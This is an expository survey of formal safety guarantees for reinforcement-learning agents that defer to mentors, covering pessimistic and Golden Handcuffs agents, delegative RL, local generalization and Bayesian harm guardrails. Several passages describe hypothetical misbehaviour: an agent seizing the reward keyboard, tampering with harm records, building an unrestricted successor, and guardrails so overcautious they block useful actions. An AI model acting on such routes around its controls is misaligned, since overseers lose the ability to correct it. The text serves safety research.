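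### Safety at all times, performance in the limit

The safety theorem holds from the first step, while the performance results hold only in the limit. The agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, but the theorems don't bound how long the mentor has to keep working. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for agents in general environments concerned on-policy prediction errors. The performance results also require the designer to keep every actual reward above some fixed positive minimum.

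The safety theorem implies that this could take a long time. "It is now step 1,000" is an event, and whatever the agent does at step 1,000 will cause it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore has to leave that step to the mentor, along with every other step whose number has a short enough description.

Cohen expected more pessimistic agents to need more observations before they start acting. In the post, he wrote that it wasn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism "where we could be confident it is safe", but he thought that much less pessimism might be enough in practice. Suppose the agent has two credible models of its reward, one in which the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard looks excellent in the second model but terrible in the first,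 so the pessimistic agent assigns it a low value. This agent only needs a benign model to be among those it keeps, whereas BoMAI needs a benign model to rank first.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a moderately pessimistic agent could outperform people. If $\kappa$ is 1%, the agent can roughly be expected to exploit any pattern that its observations make 99% certain. They guess that people miss such patterns "very often".

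### Golden Handcuffs

The pessimistic agent imagines that a new event might reduce its reward to zero. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) makes the imagined outcome far worse. Actual rewards are still between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes models in which the reward can be $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses.

The agent plans with the whole Bayes mixture, as AIXI does. Before each step, it calculates the highest expected value any policy could achieve according to the mixture. Values are normalized so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1 and a reward of $-L$ forever has a value of $-L$. If the highest value is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the "optimizing policy", which maximizes expected reward, may act.

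Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and the agent estimates a 1% chance that opening the valve will bring a reward of $-1{,}000$ forever. Even if it expects the maximum reward in the other 99% of cases, the expected value of opening the valve is about $-9$. The agent leaves the valve closed if that seems safe. If an unfamiliar alarm makes *every* action seem about as dangerous, a mentor takes over.

A similar belief can also make an agent useless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", due to Leike and Hutter, under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it deviates from some arbitrary policy. AIXI therefore follows that policy and may never learn to act well. The Golden Handcuffs agent is designed to avoid actions for a similar reason, but its mentors can take those actions and show that no punishment follows.

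### Stopping complexity

To work out which events the agent will fear, Ebtekar and Cohen use a measure of how easy it is to single out the present moment. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the $N$th exit" requires about $\log_2 N$ bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" requires a fixed number of bits, however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver has to turn off before she reaches the bridge.

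The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end, without looking ahead. It is low when something with a short description has just happened for the first time. It is also low at a step whose number has a short description, such as one million, because a short program can count to a million and halt.

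Andreev and colleagues show that, on any infinite sequence, fewer than $2^n$ points have a stopping complexity below $n$. There are therefore fewer than about $10^{15}$ moments with a complexity below 50 bits in the agent's entire future, however long it runs. (Ebtekar and Cohen use a slightly different version, in which each program has to mark its own end.)

They also define a stopping probability, $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$, the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of the history $h$. Each $k$-bit program that does so contributes $2^{-k}$. If $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that can decide whether $E$ has just happened, then the stopping probability at the first occurrence of $E$ is at least $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor.

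### The safety theorem

The proof combines any world-model program that fits the history so far with a second program, a watcher, which reads the history, including the agent's latest action, and may halt. The combined model matches the original world-model until the watcher halts, and from then on the reward is $-L$ forever.

If the watcher halts only now, the combined model has fitted the past exactly as well as the original. It has less weight only because its program is longer, by the length of the watcher plus a fixed number of bits, $c$. When we add up all the watchers that halt at this moment, the mixture's probability that the punishment starts now is at least $2^{-c}M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. The reward can't exceed 1 if there is no punishment, so the best achievable value is at most

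$$1-(L+1)\,2^{-c}M_{\text{stop}}(h).$$

This is $-1$ or less whenever $M_{\text{stop}}(h)\ge 2^{c+1}/(L+1)$, so a mentor then takes over. The same calculation works with a proposed action added to the end of the history, so an action that would trigger a simple event for the first time has a value of $-1$ or less. The optimizing policy acts only when its best action has a value above $-1$, so it never chooses such an action.

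This gives the main safety result. There is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the optimizing policy never triggers the decidable event $E$ before a mentor does. Here "never" has no probability of failure attached. The proof doesn't use the true model's prior weight either, unlike nearly all the bounds so far.

In the theorem about KL budgets, Cohen and colleagues paired each model of a human with a copy that switches to a dangerous policy when something new happens. Here the same construction protects the agent, because the copies predict punishment when something new happens.

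The theorem removes a malign hypothesis's easiest opportunities. Such a hypothesis can predict a huge benefit from opening the valve for the first time, but "the first time anyone opens the valve" has a short description, so the mixture also gives some weight to hypotheses that predict $-L$ for that event. If $L$ is large enough, the expected loss outweighs the predicted benefit, even if the malign hypothesis has nearly all the credibility.

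### The price

The agent's caution requires a lot of work from its mentors. If every actual reward is at least zero, the expected number of steps at which the agent hands over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w$ is once again the prior weight of the true world-model. For example, take an event with $K(E)=50$ bits, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w=2^{-1000}$, and optimistically set $C$ to zero. Then $L$ is $2^{50}$, and the bound is about $8\times10^{19}$ steps. At one step per second, that is about 2.5 trillion years. This is an upper bound, so the actual number could be much smaller. But $C$ is really positive, and each extra bit of $C$ doubles the bound.

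The actual number can't be small, though. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a more general version of the safety result, in which the optimizing policy can trigger $E$ for the $n$th time only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

This applies to the event "someone takes an action", which has an extremely short description and happens at every step, so its $n$th occurrence is step $n$. If the designer sets $L$ to $2^{50+C}$, the constant $C$ cancels, and the optimizing policy can't act until roughly step $7\times10^{11}$. The mentors have to choose every action before then, which would take about 23,000 years at one step per second.

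| Bits needed to describe the event | Mentors choose every action until about step | Expected safety handovers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,500 | $7\times10^{10}$ |
| 50 | $7\times10^{11}$ | $8\times10^{19}$ |
| 100 | $2\times10^{26}$ | $9\times10^{34}$ |

The middle column ignores the few bits it takes to describe "any action", and the last column sets $C$ to zero.

The Golden Handcuffs agent can't cause an early catastrophe on its own, mainly because it doesn't act early. If a malign hypothesis errs at step 10,001, a mentor is in control at that step. The hypothesis can influence the agent directly only at a later step whose number is too complicated for the agent's fear of simple events to cover.

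### Why the false alarms are limited

Every time the agent fears a punishment that doesn't come, it learns something. Let $\alpha_t$ be the probability that the mixture gives at step $t$ to a reward of $-L$ at the next step. When that reward doesn't arrive, the models that predicted it lose credibility. By an argument similar to Solomonoff's,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\alpha_t\Big]\le\ln\frac1w,$$

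which is 693 in the example. As in a deterministic world, the bound is on the plain sum instead of the sum of squares, because the true model is certain that the punishment won't come.

For a punishment feared $s$ steps ahead, the limit is $s$ times as large, as with Hutter's limits for longer forecasts. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead on average, so the discounted alarms add up to at most 100 × 693, or about 69,300. The expected value falls to $-1$ only if the discounted probability of $-L$ at that step is at least $1/L$, so there can be at most $69{,}300\,L$ handovers on average, which is the bound above.

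No similar limit applies to the probability the agent gives to being punished *eventually*. If the simplest event that has yet to occur takes $k$ bits to describe, the mixture gives a probability of at least about $2^{-k}$ to a punishment when that event occurs. Cohen and colleagues proved in their work on KL budgets that $k$ grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The agent's confidence that it will never be punished, measured in bits, can therefore grow just as slowly.

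Discounting keeps the possibility of a distant punishment from paralysing the agent. With $L=2^{50}$ and $\gamma=0.99$, even a punishment that was certain to come 3,500 steps from now would lower the present value by less than 1. A more patient agent would have to give distant punishments more weight, so the bound on handovers grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Learning from the mentors

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random to learn what their policies achieve. At step $t$, a mentor takes control with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and keeps it for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. By step one trillion, with $\gamma=0.99$, this happens about once in 10,000 steps and lasts about 460 steps. These periods take up at most 7% of the first trillion steps, and their share goes to zero.

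The agent's regret at a step is how far its value falls short of the best mentor's. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of squared regrets over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$. The average squared regret therefore goes to zero at a known rate, whereas Cohen and Hutter proved only a limit result.

The rate isn't much help at a safe value of $L$, because the bound also contains a factor of about $L^2$. With $L=2^{50}$, $w=2^{-1000}$ and a single mentor, the bound is weaker than the trivial bound of 1 per step until about step $4\times10^{100}$. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

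### Events the guarantee misses

Both the pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent avoid *triggering* $E$, so the guarantee depends heavily on the definition of $E$. Suppose $E$ is "the sensors have reported an explosion". The agent can open the valve without triggering $E$, because the report comes afterwards. The theorem then guarantees only that a mentor takes over immediately after the explosion. That may be useful if the mentor can still limit the damage, but not if the explosion is a trap.

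To prevent the explosion, $E$ has to be something like "the agent has just taken an action that will probably cause an explosion". Cohen points out in the post that taking an action which eventually causes a disaster is also an event, which happens as soon as the agent acts. But this event may be much harder to compute and have a much longer description, because a program that recognizes it has to predict the consequences of actions. If the program contains the whole true world-model, at 1,000 bits, $L$ has to be at least $2^{1000}$, and the mentors have to act for around $10^{295}$ steps. The agent might avoid the explosion for another reason, such as never having seen anyone open a valve, but designers can't count on a disaster beginning with such an obvious first step.

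For events with long descriptions, a large $L$ can even do harm. A malign hypothesis might predict a reward of $-L$ unless the agent carries out some complicated plan. If $L$ is $2^{50}$ and the plan takes far more than 50 bits to describe, the agent's aversion to doing something new may be too weak to outweigh the threat, and the theorem doesn't exclude this.

The guarantee is also weaker once a mentor has triggered $E$. For the pessimistic agent, the model $\mu_E$ is ruled out as soon as a positive reward follows $E$. The Golden Handcuffs agent retains some protection if $L$ is larger than necessary. With 20 extra bits, the optimizing policy can't trigger $E$ until about the 6,500th occurrence, but those bits multiply the bound on handovers by a million. With no extra bits, the agent may cause the second occurrence.

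Mentors can trigger an event without meaning to, and the agent can make this more likely. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer who tests for a bias towards heads is then certain to become 99% sure of it at some point, whereas the chance of this would be small with the mentor alone.

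The observer becoming 99% sure is an event that is easy to compute. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't make the choice that takes the observer past 99%. Since the event is certain to happen, the mentor almost certainly makes that choice. The mentor does so with an ordinary coin flip, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99%. Similarly, if an agent's choices overload a dam, a mentor who would never have caused a flood alone might cause one after taking over. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that mentors inherit the results of other policies' actions, and that whether mentors can always avoid bad events needs more study.

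### Useful novelty, successors and computation

Neither agent distinguishes good new events from bad ones. If curing a disease requires a simple action that no mentor has ever taken, the agent won't take it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. Emergencies raise the same problem, because they may require an action that nobody has needed before. One commenter under Cohen's post found it odd that a conservative agent wouldn't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

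The agent might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions. A mentor who later takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. If "the agent completes an unrestricted successor" had a short enough description, the theorem would cover it. But the agent could build a successor through many ordinary-looking steps, and it isn't obvious how a program could identify the last one from the history.

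Finally, nobody can run the Golden Handcuffs agent. It uses a universal prior, so no algorithm can compute its expected values or determine in general whether they have fallen to $-1$. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by limiting the time and memory of the world-models. They give an algorithm for an approximate version of their agent, but it would still be far too slow. For a practical version, Cohen imagines an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations and makes the plan look bad. The proof requires the agent to consider every sufficiently credible model, but an adversary with limited computing power could miss the one that matters.

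## Stronger guarantees under narrower assumptions

The Golden Handcuffs agent has to hand over control so often because its prior covers every computable world. A designer who assumes more about the world may get early protection with fewer handovers. But no assumption about the world can guarantee that an agent will stay safe if the computer it runs on can fail.

### Cosmic rays and certainty

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a 2019 follow-up to his post about BoMAI, Cohen imagined an agent that correctly understands what counts as evidence about human values. It can learn almost any values, depending on what it observes, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and with some positive probability they flip exactly the bits that turn the agent's real observations into that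 sequence. The agent therefore can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

The argument doesn't undermine a limit guarantee. Over a long run, the share of flipped bits settles at a very small value, and Cohen expected a competent learner to cope with that. He was willing to accept the risk of "insanely inconvenient cosmic ray activity", but he wanted to know whether theorists could aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

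Stronger guarantees are possible under narrower assumptions, because the argument rules out only a failure probability of exactly zero. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, and misleading a new agent takes 100 particular flips, which have a $10^{-600}$ chance of all happening. One commenter noted that an agent with more data would plausibly need more evidence to change its mind. If the number of flips required grows by one with each step, the total risk over an infinite lifetime is still about $10^{-600}$. If 100 flips were always enough, the agent would be certain to fail eventually.

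A lifetime guarantee with a small $\delta$ can hold despite a risk of this size. Another commenter suggested a "probably approximately correct" bound instead. After $T$ steps, the agent would be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $\delta$ would shrink as $T$ grew. Unlike a limit guarantee, such a bound gives a time by which the agent is probably close to optimal. It still allows a catastrophe before then if "optimal" means the best the agent can do from wherever it has ended up. The commenter doubted that anyone could prove such a bound for general environments.

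Kosoy replied that her own design was safe "not just asymptotically".

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

The design comes from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019). The environment has finitely many states and is a Markov decision process, meaning that the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows the states, the actions and the reward in each state. It has $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true, and each specifies the transition probabilities and the policy of an advisor, Kosoy's term for the mentor. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor.

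Kosoy defines a trap by its effect on the very long run. Let $Q_\gamma(s,a)$ be the highest value the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with discount factor $\gamma$ and values between 0 and 1. An action avoids traps if no other action in that state has a higher value of

$$Q^0(s,a)=\lim_{\gamma\to 1}Q_\gamma(s,a).$$

A breakdown that takes 100 steps to repair does not affect $Q^0$, because the share of the future taken up by those steps shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. An explosion that ends all reward, however, lowers $Q^0$.

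The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap. In every state, it must also have a probability greater than some $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The agent starts by giving all $N$ hypotheses equal credibility, and it discards any whose credibility falls below a threshold $\eta$. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its credibility, and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action, and if so, it delegates to the advisor.

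As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the real advisor might take, and none of these is a trap. The true hypothesis starts with credibility $1/N$, so by Ville's inequality the chance that its credibility ever falls to $\eta$ is at most $\eta N$. The term $\eta N$ also appears in Kosoy's regret bound.

The check resembles the consensus imitator's, but the imitator also copies how often the mentor takes each action. Kosoy's agent can take an action every time, even if the advisor takes it only 1% of the time. It can therefore do much better than its advisor, but it depends more on the advisor never making an error. If the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of opening the plant's valve, the check would no longer stop the agent from opening it, and a wrong hypothesis might recommend it. In the comments under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*,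 Kosoy described a later version that tolerates a small probability of such errors.

Regret here is the gap between the agent's expected value and the best achievable from the start, so an agent gets no credit for acting optimally inside a trap. Kosoy proves that, for a sufficiently long planning horizon,

$$\text{regret}\le C\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|A|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

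where $C$ is a constant, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much reward a non-fatal error can cost. If entering a trap early on would cost the agent 0.5 in value, a regret of 0.01 limits the chance of doing so to about 2%.

The agent's planning horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on regret by a factor of 10, while the typical number of delegations grows at most about tenfold. The number of hypotheses is a bigger problem, because the required horizon rises steeply with it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, two actions, $\bar t=9$ and $C=1$, a regret bound of 0.01 requires a horizon of about $5\times10^{11}$ steps for two hypotheses and $8\times10^{28}$ steps for a thousand. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

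The agent gives up nearly all the hypotheses in a universal prior. Its finite list of states also excludes many malign hypotheses. A hypothesis can't predict that a familiar action in a familiar state will have a new effect at step 10,001 unless the state records the step number.

Kosoy expected to extend the result beyond finite lists of states. One idea was to assume that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. A commenter objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most actions that seem reasonable on the surface don't have very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

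### Learning from similar situations

If the list of states is finite, an agent that runs for long enough can ask about every one. In practice, an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues replace the list with an assumption about similarity. They score an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

They describe each situation $x$ by $n$ numbers. Let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action and $\mu_t(x,a)$ the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

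$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

An agent in situation $x$ that copies what the mentor did in $x'$ therefore increases the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

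Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. This total regret must go to zero as $T$ grows, whereas standard learning theory requires only the average regret per step to go to zero.

Local generalization isn't enough on its own. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the situations from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are a million sections, 100 million steps and $L=1$, and the agent asks at most 100,000 questions. The agent then asks nothing in at least 900,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes about 45 million errors, each with an average risk of catastrophe of one in four million. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about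 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The same construction works against any agent whose share of steps with questions goes to zero.

A positive result also requires the agent to know a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension. If the dimension is $d$, a learner that is told the right answer after every guess can limit itself to $d$ mistakes. Another version uses the VC dimension, a different measure of the class's complexity, and requires some randomness in which situations arise.

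The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's answers. To keep learning, it also asks for help at random steps. When the algorithm proposes an action, the agent looks for a similar situation in which it asked and the mentor chose the same action. If there isn't one, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of errors, and the similarity check limits the damage from each. In the chemical plant, the mentor has never opened the valve, so the agent always asks when the algorithm proposes opening it.

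Up to constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. In a later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues improve the rate for questions to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows what these rates give for a trillion steps, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

| Numbers describing a situation, $n$ | Regret, first paper | Share of steps with a question, first paper | Share of steps with a question, later paper |
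|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 27% | 52% | 28% |
| 100 | 87% | 93% | 87% |

If each situation were described by 100 numbers, far fewer than a camera image contains, the agent would still need the mentor's answer on most steps after a trillion steps. The agent starts with no data and has to ask questions across the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations could improve the rates considerably.

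The later paper's main result is about reward. Actions with lasting effects can leave the agent and the mentor in different situations, so Plaut and colleagues compare separate runs of the two from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent gets less reward than the mentor at every later step.

They split this loss into two parts. One comes from the agent acting worse than the mentor would have in the same situations, and the other comes from the agent reaching worse situations. For the second part, they assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation changes the probabilities of what happens next only slightly. Each change can lose the agent at most the reward of the remaining steps, so the total loss is at most about $T$ times the sum of the changes. That sum shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so the average loss per step does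 too.

As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for an infinite set of states with irreversible actions and no resets. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward, while theirs is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's. On the other hand, their theorem doesn't require the mentor to avoid traps. It still holds if the mentor eventually causes a catastrophe, but then it guarantees little. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

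The agent needs no prior over world-models, but it needs a reliable way to tell whether a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to rate the two spots as very different. The theorem assumes the agent detects unfamiliar situations perfectly, but detecting them even reliably is still an open problem.

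The assumption also rules out changes the agent can't observe. Suppose the mentor has safely opened a valve many times, but at step 10,001 opening it becomes fatal, although every reading is the same as before. An agent that relies on similarity may open the valve, whereas one with a universal prior would have considered the possibility that it had become fatal.

### A bound on the probability of harm

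*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Bayesian approach but separates prediction from action. Another system proposes an action, and a Bayesian predictor estimates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm. A guardrail rejects the action if this bound is above a threshold.

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each proposed action, the predictor multiplies each model's credibility by that model's predicted probability of harm, then uses the model with the highest product. The result is only a limit guarantee that, after some finite number of observations, the chosen model never predicts a lower probability of harm than the true one.

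The second result drops the assumption of independence and holds from the first step. It uses the same top set as the consensus imitator, this time for models of the world. If $\alpha<\delta w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step $t$ and for every proposed action $a$,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{top set}}P(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau).$$

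As with the imitator, the true model stays in the top set with that probability. While it is there, the most pessimistic model in the set predicts at least as much harm as the true model does.

In the first chemical plant example, the true model has a prior weight of 1/17. With $\delta=1\%$, any $\alpha$ below about 0.0006 is small enough. At step 10,001, the true model predicts an explosion if the valve opens, so the guardrail rejects opening it, even though the malign hypothesis has 94% of the credibility. If the malign hypothesis also predicts an explosion when the valve stays closed, the guardrail rejects both actions, and the plant needs a safe default or a mentor.

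This theorem applies to any countable set of models that includes the truth, such as the computable world-models in a universal prior, so it doesn't require a smaller class. But the designer gives up any assurance that the guardrail will allow useful actions. A universal prior includes models that fit all the evidence so far and predict harm from whatever the agent does next. With a small enough $\alpha$, one of them may always be in the top set. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest demonstrations from a mentor as a possible solution.

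Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk over a lifetime. To keep the total risk of a million actions below 1%, the limit for each action has to be about one in 100 million.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small gambling task. An agent chose among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An action's average reward depended on which features counted, and all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets of features were equally likely at the start. If the reward exceeded a certain level, the device exploded and the episode ended. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

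With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail based on the second theorem rarely rejected an action, and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, the results were similar to those of a guardrail that used the average prediction of all the models. With that simpler guardrail, the agent never died at strict thresholds but often died at looser ones.

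The true model's weight was 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. At larger values, the estimates were still at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large $\alpha$ usually made the estimate too low.

The oracle also has a version of BoMAI's memory-cell problem. One model predicts harm, and another predicts only whether the computer will *record* harm. With a small $\alpha$, the top set very probably contains both models while the records are accurate. If the first model classifies tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

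### Harm that requires many errors

The oracle theorem assumes exact Bayesian inference, but a real predictor would be a trained neural network that only approximates it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether a dangerous predictor might emerge during training. Their proposed system learns to estimate the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign to statements in ordinary language. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

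With enough computation, the predictor should approach the exact Bayesian probabilities. If a guardrail that used those probabilities would be safe, the trained system is safe in the limit. The main theorem extends this to every step of training. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. At any training step $t$,

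$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous at } t)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors by their overall distance from the Bayesian answers. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite. The difficult part is showing that the product of the two quantities is small, and the paper offers plausibility arguments for that.

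The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing directly steers training towards dangerous predictors. The argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. Suppose a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users requires it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

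The same calculation gives a useless bound when one error is enough to cause harm. If any of 10,000 independent errors could cause the explosion at the plant, and 1% of predictors make each one, nearly every predictor makes at least one. The inequality still holds, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ can then be close to 1. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

The guarantees also define danger by the Bayesian probabilities, which may not match the real world. If a malign hypothesis has nearly all the credibility and predicts that opening the valve is harmless, a predictor that accurately estimates those probabilities may give a low risk. Under the theorem, that predictor wouldn't count as dangerous even if the explosion killed many people. The paper treats whether the data are good enough to reveal such hazards as a separate problem.

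Designers can't calculate either factor in practice. They could search for dangerous predictors in repeated training runs, and finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The $t$ in this theorem counts training steps, so a low probability at every $t$ means a predictor is unlikely to be dangerous no matter when training stops. That low probability doesn't limit the chance that a predictor outside the dangerous set makes one fatal error on its first day of use.
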